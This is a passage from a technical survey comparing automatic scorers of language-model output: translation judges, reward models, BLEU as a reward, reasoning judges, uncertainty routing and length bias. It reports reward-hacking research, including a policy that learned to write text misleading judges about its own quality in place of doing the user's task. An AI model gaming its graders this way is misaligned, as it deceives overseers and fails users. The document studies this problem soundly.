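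The 2026 results look different. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on translation models, reprints the conference's figures for eight translation directions. The column for single translations gives the correlation between differences in a scorer's ratings and differences in the human ratings.

| Scorer | Kind | Single translations | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
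| Gemini 3.6 Flash | judge, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | judge, no reference | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | overlap metric | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | trained metric | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | overlap metric | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| GEMBA with Llama 3.3 70B | judge, no reference | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| BERTScore | representation similarity | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
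| CometKiwi-22 | trained metric, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

Strong judges now lead both in ranking translation systems and in scoring single translations. The overlap metrics chrF and spBLEU (a version of BLEU that uses parts of words) come close to them in ranking systems but are well behind on single translations. The judge built on Llama 3.3 70B has a lower average than chrF, so the choice of model matters as much as the kind of scorer. CometKiwi is last, although it won part of Gehrmann's experiment. Its training data were ratings of much older translation systems, whose errors probably differ from those of current systems.

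The change since 2025 is partly due to a change of method. In 2026, WMT used a different measure for single translations and planned to show annotators three translations side by side, which should make their ratings easier to compare. The best judges can also be small open models. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' 2026 report with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, likewise found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked systems better than trained metrics did.

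### Combining scores

Scorers with different weaknesses might do better when combined. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this on new tasks with few human ratings. A language model writes criteria and rubrics for the task, and a judge applies them. The method then adds suitable candidates from a bank of 48 published metrics, standardises all the scores and fits a regression to about 80 human ratings. The regression weights each score by its covariance with the ratings, so a criterion with a covariance of 0.6 gets three times the weight of one with 0.2, even if the two largely measure the same thing.

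The table gives Kendall's τ with human ratings. A τ of 0.34 means the scorer orders 67% of pairs the same way people do, ignoring ties.

| Task | Best single published metric | Qwen3 32B judge | AutoMetrics with Qwen3 32B | GPT-4o-mini judge | AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chat helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
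| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

With Qwen, the combination comes first on all five tasks, though its gains on chat helpfulness and travel plans are within the margin of error. With GPT-4o-mini, it fails on travel plans, a dataset of only 72 examples. The comparison with the prompted judge also favours the combination, because it learned from human ratings and the judge did not. Mixing scores was not enough by itself, since MetaMetrics, an earlier method that fits a regression to published metrics alone, did worse than the best single metric on every task.

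Voting among judges has worked less well. Mikhailov and colleagues took majority votes among five, nine and twelve judges, and none of the votes beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. In the 2026 translation results, the best ensemble averaged 0.826, just below the single Gemini judge. At the previous year's conference, Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues did improve on individual scorers with an ensemble in *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task*, but only when they chose its members well.

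Majority votes help most when the judges make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time would reach 78% by majority if their mistakes were independent, but would stay at 70% if their mistakes were identical. Gehrmann's experiment suggests that judges are closer to making identical mistakes. Its judges were each right on 70% to 74% of the summaries, so any two would have agreed on about 60% of them if their mistakes had been independent, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%.

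### How far human disagreement limits the tests

People agree with one another on only 73% of the SEAHORSE labels, which limits how well any scorer can do. Let *q* be the share of annotators who would give the more popular label to an item. Two annotators chosen at random agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If the same share of annotators chooses the popular label on every item, 73% agreement between annotators implies that this share is 84%. A scorer that always gave the popular label would then match a single annotator's label 84% of the time. If annotators were instead unanimous on 46% of items and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but no scorer could match more than 73% of the labels. The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 73% and 84%, and the best judge's 73.9% may be close to it.

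By the same reasoning, the highest score a judge could get on MT-Bench is somewhere between 81% and 89%, because Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed on 81% of its pairs when neither declared a tie. The judges in Norman and colleagues' audit already scored between 79% and 85%, so a better judge has little room to score higher. More annotators per pair would help where most people prefer the same answer, because a majority vote would recover that preference, but not where opinion is evenly divided.

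Human ratings of translations vary widely too. In a test described in *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators with degrees in English scored 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Translation experts revised the scores and averaged them to produce a standard. When choosing the better of two translations, the annotators matched that standard only 54.7% of the time on average, even though it was based on their own scores. Tencent's rubric-based judge matched it 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The paper also presents the judge as more stable, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, but that figure measures variation across repeated runs of one judge, while the human figure measures variation among ten people.

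*CompactQE* reports that when ranking systems, small judges agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. This can happen because one person's ratings are noisy, and it doesn't show that the judge understands translation better than people do. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks, models agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, but both levels of agreement were low. Matching a human annotator can therefore be weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

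Labels based on checked answers have no such ceiling, apart from errors in the checking. We can therefore be more confident that strong judges lead in mathematics and on JudgeBench than in any ranking based on preferences. Strong judges also have the best recent record on translation, though chrF needs little compute and is an alternative for ranking whole systems. Reward models trained on suitable pairs did best on refusals and on detecting answers that stray from the question. For general chat quality, the leading scorers are often too close to tell apart using human labels.

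## What happens when a score becomes a training target

The comparisons so far tested scorers on existing responses. Training changes the policy so that its responses score higher, and those responses may gradually become unlike any text used to check the scorer. How much this matters depends on how developers use the score.

### Five uses of a score

Developers can use a score to filter training data, provide the reward in reinforcement learning, select a response in best-of-n sampling, monitor training, or evaluate the final model.

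| Use | Overlap metric | Reward model | LLM judge | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | with references | yes | yes | yes, under a fixed model |
| Reward | with references | yes | yes | possible, but favours predictable text |
| Best-of-n | only by comparing samples with each other | yes | yes | possible, but favours predictable text |
| Monitoring | with references | yes | yes | yes, on held-out text |
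| Final evaluation | with references | possible, but uncommon | yes | mainly for base models |

Overlap metrics require references, which developers can collect for training and test prompts but not for a question a user has just typed. Without a reference, developers can still use an overlap metric in best-of-n sampling by keeping the sample that overlaps most with the others.

Developers also often use reward models to filter training data. Malik and colleagues describe rejection sampling, which was used for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, rank them with a reward model and train on the best. An LLM judge can also supply a reward by scoring responses against a rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extracts a checklist from each instruction and rewards responses for the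 items they satisfy.

Total scoring time depends on how long each score takes and how many scores each use requires. Chang and colleagues timed one score at 0.8 milliseconds for SacreBLEU, 39 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 73 milliseconds for a 27-billion-parameter one. Their main training runs used 5,000 prompts with eight responses each. Scoring those 40,000 responses one at a time would take 32 seconds with SacreBLEU and 26 minutes with the smaller reward model.

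A judge that reasons before grading uses far more compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one that wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per grade, so 40,000 grades would take about 39 million tokens. They used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. Pairwise judging made training roughly six times longer, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses per prompt.

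Best-of-n needs no training, but choosing among 16 responses means generating and scoring all 16 for every request. Final evaluation needs the fewest scores, often one for each of a few hundred prompts, so developers can afford an expensive judge or human raters.

### Are reward models a kind of metric?

One scorer can fill several of these roles, which is part of Gehrmann's argument that reward models and evaluation metrics are much the same thing. The argument has three premises.

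The first is that both take generated text and score it. Some metrics also need a reference, but CometKiwi, like a reward model, doesn't.

The second premise is that both are meant to match human judgments of quality. Their developers therefore face the same decisions, such as which people to ask, how much expertise they need, and whether to collect ratings or comparisons. The premise fits learned metrics better than it fits token F1, which measures closeness to a known answer regardless of what people think of the wording.

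Gehrmann's third premise is that both kinds of scorer fail in the same ways. Researchers have found that some scorers of each kind respond to features that only tend to accompany quality, such as a confident tone or a polished style. Training against either kind can also produce text that scores well without being good. For example, some early models trained on overlap scores wrote disfluent text full of words from the reference text. Researchers responded by mixing the reward with cross-entropy or adding hand-written rewards, and later by switching to metrics that compare meaning. Gehrmann notes that the InstructGPT paper cites none of this work.

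Gehrmann concludes that the two fields should share methods and test their scorers on each other's benchmarks. CometKiwi's success on part of a reward model benchmark supports this. But Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge and discusses three differences that count against treating the scorers as interchangeable.

A metric usually covers one task, while a general reward model covers every kind of request. Rubrics narrow this gap because each criterion works like a small metric, but someone still has to choose and weight the criteria.

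A reward model enforces one organisation's policies. RewardBench 2 includes a request for instructions to build a homemade tattoo gun and labels a refusal as the right response. A company that preferred to give instructions with hygiene warnings would want its reward model to fail that item. Gehrmann therefore doubts that general benchmarks can compare reward models built for different policies. This objection is weaker for mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on the company.

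The last is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is compatible with all three premises. The law applies to each scorer separately, so the scorer used as the reward can't also be used as evidence that training worked, even if both jobs call for the same kind of model. This raises the question of how different the scorer used for evaluation has to be from the one used for training.

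### How optimisation finds a scorer's mistakes

A scorer can score almost all of a policy's responses correctly and still be a bad training target. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses to a prompt contain a flaw that the scorer wrongly rewards with very high scores, and it scores the rest correctly. The scorer would look nearly perfect in a test on randomly chosen responses.

Best-of-n picks a flawed response whenever at least one of the samples has the flaw, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. For reinforcement learning, suppose that the flawed responses score 3 points higher than all the others. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives their share as

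$$\frac{0.01\, e^{3/\beta}}{0.01\, e^{3/\beta} + 0.99}$$

| How the response is produced | Chance that it has the flaw |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 1% |
| Best of 16 | 15% |
| Best of 100 | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | 80% |

The scorer is the same in every row, but stronger optimisation makes its rare mistake common. A KL penalty limits this effect, though it also limits how much the policy can improve.

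Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established the standard experiment on this problem in 2022. They treated one scorer as the true ("gold") standard, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their gold scores eventually fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. They have since mostly studied which scorers delay the fall, and whether a rising gold score can be trusted.

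### BLEU as a reward

Chang and colleagues found that BLEU worked better than expected as a training target, although the history of overlap rewards made over-optimisation seem likely. BLEU had already come close to reward models at predicting users' choices, with 74.2% agreement, compared with 76.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 65.1% for picking by length. The latest version of their paper, from October 2025, gives two figures for the 27-billion-parameter model: 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% alongside the main results.

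They then trained three base models with GRPO, using BLEU against a single reference as the reward. For comparison, they also ran supervised fine-tuning on the references and GRPO with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
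| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Chang and colleagues call BLEU competitive with the reward model, which is fair for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and for Llama. On the smaller Qwen model, however, training with BLEU gained only 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the reward model. A random reward gave no meaningful gain, so the improvement from BLEU is not just an effect of running GRPO.

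The last row is a bigger problem for using BLEU in practice. Fine-tuning for the same number of steps beat BLEU on both Qwen models and nearly tied with it on Llama. Both methods learn from the same references, but fine-tuning doesn't have to generate and score eight responses per prompt. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair, since equal steps mean several passes over the data for fine-tuning and one for GRPO. Still, a developer who already has good references would have reason to try fine-tuning first.

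Chang and colleagues also used BLEU to select the training prompts. They scored the base model's responses to 50,000 prompts and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. In a smaller experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on 1,000 low-BLEU prompts gave an average of 45.3, against 40.7 for random prompts. High-BLEU prompts gave 33.4, slightly worse than no training. The choice of prompts therefore made more difference than the choice between BLEU and the reward model. Selecting prompts by BLEU didn't seem to put the reward model at a disadvantage, because using the prompts that were hardest according to the reward model gave similar results for Qwen and worse ones for Llama.

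The references mattered as much as the prompts. With the same 1,000 prompts, references from the original dataset, about half of them written by people, led to the score of 45.3. References from o4-mini led to 42.9, and references from Gemini 2.5 Pro to only 34.6, almost no improvement. Yet in the earlier test, BLEU with Gemini's references had agreed with users 69.5% of the time, well above the rate for picking by length. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training, so the brevity penalty may have pushed it towards a length it couldn't reach.

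Chang and colleagues checked for reward hacking with a human evaluation of 120 pairs of responses from the 7-billion-parameter models. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as the reward-model-trained model's in 67.5% of cases. The second did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model-trained model's response in the other 47.5%. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't seen any outputs beforehand and didn't know which model wrote which response. When both chose a winner, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.34). The test is too small to establish that the two models are equally good, but the annotators would probably have noticed text as disfluent as that of earlier BLEU-trained systems.

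On two of three question sets, the automatic fact-checker VeriScore also rated the BLEU-trained model's claims as better supported than those of the model trained with the reward model. The two models tied on the third set. VeriScore checks claims against web search results, but not whether they answer the question.

Chang and colleagues attribute the better results to stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. BLEU also has an advantage as a target because practically the only text with a perfect score is the reference, which somebody has accepted as a good answer, whereas nobody knows what text would get the highest possible score from a reward model. Scores below the maximum are less safe. Answer B, which gives the wrong year for the fall of the Berlin Wall, has a BLEU of 0.841, so a policy that started with answers like C would get a higher reward for switching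 to B.

These runs were also short, with one pass over 5,000 prompts, and Chang and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on writing-related prompts. Their results don't show that BLEU would remain a good reward under much longer training or for mathematics, where its scores agreed poorly with people's judgments.

### A good selector can be a poor reward

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results well (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models) but predict reinforcement learning results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table below shows six of the 17 reward models. The best-of-n and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

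| Reward model built on | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

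The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The reward model in the first row was the best of the 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling, yet it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. The reward model in the fifth row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but raised the policy's score by 6.1 points. Accuracy still matters at the bottom of the range, since a reward model trained on reversed labels made the policy far worse.

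Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in lineage. The first reward model comes from Llama's official instruction-tuned version and the policy from Tülu's, although both descend from the same base model. The drop was smaller when the reward model shared the policy's lineage but was trained only on Skywork's pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. The researchers advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the leading model. Other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, did not predict PPO results any better.

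Best-of-n probably hides the problem because the reward model only scores responses from the starting policy. PPO keeps changing the policy, so the reward model has to score text that the test did not include. The scale of the rewards may also contribute. Two reward models that rank responses the same way can need different KL penalties, and Malik and colleagues tried only two penalty strengths on the mismatched models.

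The lineage rule is unlikely to hold everywhere. Chang and colleagues' reward model was built on Llama, but it improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy by 11.6 points and the Llama policy by only 2.5. They used a different training algorithm and different benchmarks, so this doesn't directly contradict the PPO results, but it shows that a reward model from another family can work. Malik and colleagues couldn't test this because they used only reward models that shared the policy's tokeniser.

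### Reasoning judges as rewards

Judges that reason before grading do better on many static tests, so they might also be harder to over-optimise. Liu and colleagues tested this with a design like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As the gold standard, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which graded responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on its grades, then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

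The non-reasoning judges learned to output the grade directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded grades close to the gold judge's. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect), and what happened to the gold judge's grades when a policy trained against that judge.

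| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold grades late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | rose |

Every policy eventually earned close to the maximum grade from the judge it trained against. With non-reasoning judges, the gold grades rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold grades kept rising, especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps.

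Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict these results. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, but only training against the reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge graded highly. Over-optimisation was also worse with judges that had learned to reason in about 43 tokens than with those that used about 200, and judges that used nearly 1,000 did best.

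Liu and colleagues also read the responses behind these numbers, which alone would suggest a clear success for reasoning judges. They found that the policy they examined most closely, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to write text that misled the judge about its quality instead of doing what the user asked. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected did this. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times but could not fix the problem.

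The same policy also scored well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, a different judge (GPT-4.1) and pairwise comparison instead of grades. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, against 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A second version, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The other two policies did not do as well.

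The most likely explanation is that the reasoning judges imitated the gold judge closely enough to share its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit them could also exploit the gold judge. The judges trained without the imitation stage failed, which fits this explanation. GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that judges from different training runs share some weaknesses, though both models date from 2025, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether newer judges are harder to exploit.

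A second scorer, which Goodhart's law is usually taken to recommend, is useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the reward. In this experiment, evaluating with two other scorers, the gold judge and GPT-4.1, did not reveal the problem. For the Berlin Wall question, a program that extracts the date would be a better check than a second judge, because claims in the answer about its own quality would not affect the result. No such program exists for creative writing, so someone has to read a sample of the responses.

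### Sending uncertain cases to a judge

A reward model makes some of its mistakes on text unlike its training data, and an LLM judge may handle such text better. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that needs little compute to score most pairs and send only the unfamiliar ones to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

This requires a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. Disagreement between the scores of several reward models is an unreliable measure, because training on preference pairs leaves each model free to add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. Two equally good models can therefore give the same response different scores. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with a reward model that reads two responses together and outputs the difference in their rewards, which cancels the constant. They run the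 model on both orders of the responses and average the results to reduce position bias.

Their model's output layer computes a raw difference *g* and divides it by an uncertainty *u*:

$$p = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here φ is a list of features computed from the pair's hidden state, and Σ is a matrix that is large in directions the training pairs rarely covered. The constant λ sets the strength of the effect. For a familiar pair, *u* is close to 1. A *u* of 1.4 would shrink a raw difference of 2 to 1.43. If *u* exceeds a threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's difference.

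A small *g*, by contrast, means that people would probably be split between the two responses. Xu and colleagues don't route on it, because a better judge can't settle a question people disagree on. Answers A and C might be such a pair. The reward model could have been trained on many short and padded answers and still predict an even split.

The differences are enough for reinforcement learning. With *K* responses to a prompt, the advantage of response *i* is its average difference from the others:

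$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \big(r_i - r_j\big)$$

If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and 1, their advantages are 1.5, −1.5 and 0. A verdict from the judge counts as a near-certain preference. If that means 99%, it becomes a difference of 4.6, and a tie becomes 0.

Xu and colleagues compared this routing with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table shows results on the original RewardBench.

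| Share of pairs judged | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, presumably because they were harder, but the method still did better than random routing in the same amount of time. In about 540 seconds, it reached 90.6% by judging 24.1% of the pairs, while random routing reached 89.1% by judging 42.5%. The absolute times are a weaker measure of computation because the judge ran on a remote service that handled 200 requests a minute. At that rate, judging all 2,985 pairs takes about 900 seconds, which is most of the 1,113 seconds.

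The benefit was larger on RM-Bench, a test in which wrong answers often have the more attractive style. Judging 44% of the pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random routing and 88.1% for judging every pair. The gap between 81.9% and 88.1% shows that the reward model was also wrong on many pairs that it treated as familiar.

Much less of the improvement remained after training. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 20,000 prompts and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, which started at 24.5%. Training with the reward model alone raised it to 28.1%, and routing 18.3% of the pairs to the judge by uncertainty raised it to 29.8%. Routing a similar share at random gave 28.5%, but routing 6.4% at random gave only 26.5%, which is lower than using no judge. A better judge shouldn't make the reward worse, so either the win rates vary by a point or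 two between runs or the large differences assigned to the judge's verdicts disrupted training. In either case, a gain of 1.7 points over the reward model alone is weak evidence that routing produces a better policy. The final evaluation also relied on LLM judges, so it could have missed the kind of failure that Liu and colleagues found only by reading the responses.

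## Length: which scores favour longer or shorter answers

Suppose a judge compares two models' responses to 1,000 prompts and picks the longer response 650 times. That count alone doesn't show that the judge is biased towards length, because longer responses are often more complete. Instructions for changing a tyre that cover every step will usually be longer than instructions that skip two of them, and a judge may pick the longer set because the shorter one is missing steps.

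People also tend to pick longer responses. In PRIMEAPE, the seven-language benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators favoured the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used preference pairs from Anthropic in which annotators chose the longer response 58% of the time. A scorer that picked the longer response at these rates might agree with people on every pair.

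A reward model might be using length as a shortcut. Annotators chose the longer response in 58% of the pairs in Zhao and colleagues' data, so a scorer that looked only at length could be right 58% of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where annotators chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. For example, a reward model that is right on 85% of the first group and 55% of the second has an overall accuracy of 72.4%. Another that is right on 72% of both has almost the same overall accuracy, but is much more accurate when annotators chose the shorter response.

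### Four ways to control for length

To find out whether length itself affects a score, researchers have to separate it from content. They mostly use four controls.

| Control | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | a response and a longer version with no new content | the extra words may add information, or make the text worse |
| Truncation | a complete response and a version with the end cut off | a scorer that only counts words also passes |
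| Matched length | responses of about the same length | limiting length also limits content |
| Regression | all responses, with a statistical adjustment for length | the adjustment can remove credit for useful content |

Tests for length bias work best when they use both padding and truncation. If a scorer rates a complete response above a truncated one, the cause could be the difference in length or the missing content. Padding adds length without adding content, so if the padded response also scores higher, length is the likelier cause, and if padding leaves the score unchanged, the cause is probably content.

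The best-known use of regression is the length-controlled win rate, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. They fit a model that predicts the judge's verdicts from the two systems being compared, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Leaving out difficulty, the predicted probability of a win is roughly

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b \tanh(\Delta \ell / s)\big)$$

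Here *a* is the system's advantage at equal length, $\Delta \ell$ is how much longer its response is, and *s* is a typical length difference. The tanh function levels off, so a response that is ten times longer doesn't get ten times the effect. Setting $\Delta \ell$ to 0 gives the length-controlled win rate. If *a* is 0.2 and the length term adds 0.5 on every prompt, the raw win rate is σ(0.7) = 67% and the length-controlled win rate is σ(0.2) = 55%.

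The 55% estimates how the judge would have voted if the responses had been equally long. The regression can't distinguish a system that wins by padding from one that wins because its longer responses cover more steps, some of which would be lost if the responses were shortened. A length-controlled win rate is therefore a useful check on a system that writes a lot, but it can underrate one whose extra length is useful.

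### Overlap metrics follow the reference's length

Whether an overlap metric favours longer or shorter text depends on its formula and on the length of the reference. Recall ranks the padded Answer C about the Berlin Wall above the short Answer A, while precision and BLEU rank A first, even though BLEU's brevity penalty lowers A's score.

The effect is easiest to see in a response whose only fault is its length. The table uses a 20-word reference with no repeated words.

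| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 words of the reference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| The whole reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The whole reference and 20 words that match nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

F1 and BLEU both favour responses close to the reference's length. F1 penalizes a response half that length exactly as much as one twice that length, while BLEU penalizes the shorter one more.

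One can also work out when adding a word pays. Adding one word that matches with probability *p* raises the expected F1 only if

$$\frac{2(m_1 + p)}{|y| + |r| + 1} > \frac{2\,m_1}{|y| + |r|}$$

which simplifies to $p > F_1 / 2$. Answer A has an F1 of 0.714, so another word would need a better than 36% chance of matching. For precision, the chance would have to exceed the current precision of 83%. For recall, any chance at all is enough. A policy trained on recall therefore has a reason to keep writing, and one trained on F1 has a reason to stop once its next words become guesses.

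The choice of reference therefore affects which answer length BLEU favours. If C were the reference instead of the plain sentence, C would score a perfect 1 and A's score would drop from 0.544 to 0.05, mostly because of the brevity penalty. Answer B, which is wrong, would score 0.15, higher than A because it is slightly longer.

### Summed and averaged losses

A score based on cross-entropy can favour short or long text, depending on whether one sums the loss over the tokens or averages it. Suppose each word of A and C is one token, and a fixed model gives every token of A a probability of 0.5 and every token of C 0.7.

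| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, short) | 6 | −log 0.5 = 0.69 | 4.16 | 0.69 |
| C (right, padded) | 22 | −log 0.7 = 0.36 | 7.85 | 0.36 |

A lower loss means more probable text, so the total loss favours A and the average loss favours C. Both results are correct, because A as a whole is about 40 times as probable as C, but C's words are easier to predict on average.

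Total loss always favours shorter text, since extra tokens can't lower it. Averaging the loss per token can favour longer text instead, because the average falls whenever a new token's loss is below the current average. For example, adding stock phrases after a hard-to-predict word, such as a year, lowers the average.

The same choice affects DPO, where a response's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. Suppose annotators chose C over A, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. A's total rises by 0.30 and C's by 1.10, so the gap moves 0.80 in C's favour and the loss falls. If annotators had chosen A, the same change would raise the loss. If annotators choose the longer response more often than not across the dataset, these small shifts will tend to add up to a preference for length.

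Zhao and colleagues list several corrections that researchers have tried. Ryan Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO objective. SamPO normalises the log-ratios per token. SimPO drops the starting policy from the formula and uses the average log-probability of each response, with a minimum margin between the preferred and rejected responses. Averaging stops long responses from gaining reward just by having more tokens, but it can reward predictable filler, as the table shows.

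In GRPO, the length effect comes from how the loss weights each response's tokens. The original version divides each response's loss by its length, which spreads an advantage of 1 or −1 over all the response's tokens.

| | Weight per token, 10-token response | Weight per token, 40-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (advantage 1) | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Wrong answer (advantage −1) | −0.100 | −0.025 |

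GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so shorter right answers get a stronger push per token and longer wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token. When the policy answers wrongly, training therefore favours longer responses. Researchers at Sea AI Lab pointed this out in 2025 and argued that it explained part of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. The Hugging Face formula averages over all the tokens in the group, which also gives every token in a group the same weight for a given advantage. In all of these versions, the reward itself may be independent of length.

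### Reward models: from a strong preference to a reversed one

There was strong evidence that early reward models favoured longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated dialogue preferences (RLCD). Responses became longer with all three. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted responses by length into 20-token bands and measured the improvement in reward within each band.

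They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the response has *L* tokens, a target set for each dataset. The win rates below are against the policy before PPO, with prompted OpenAI models as judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
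| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain found within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

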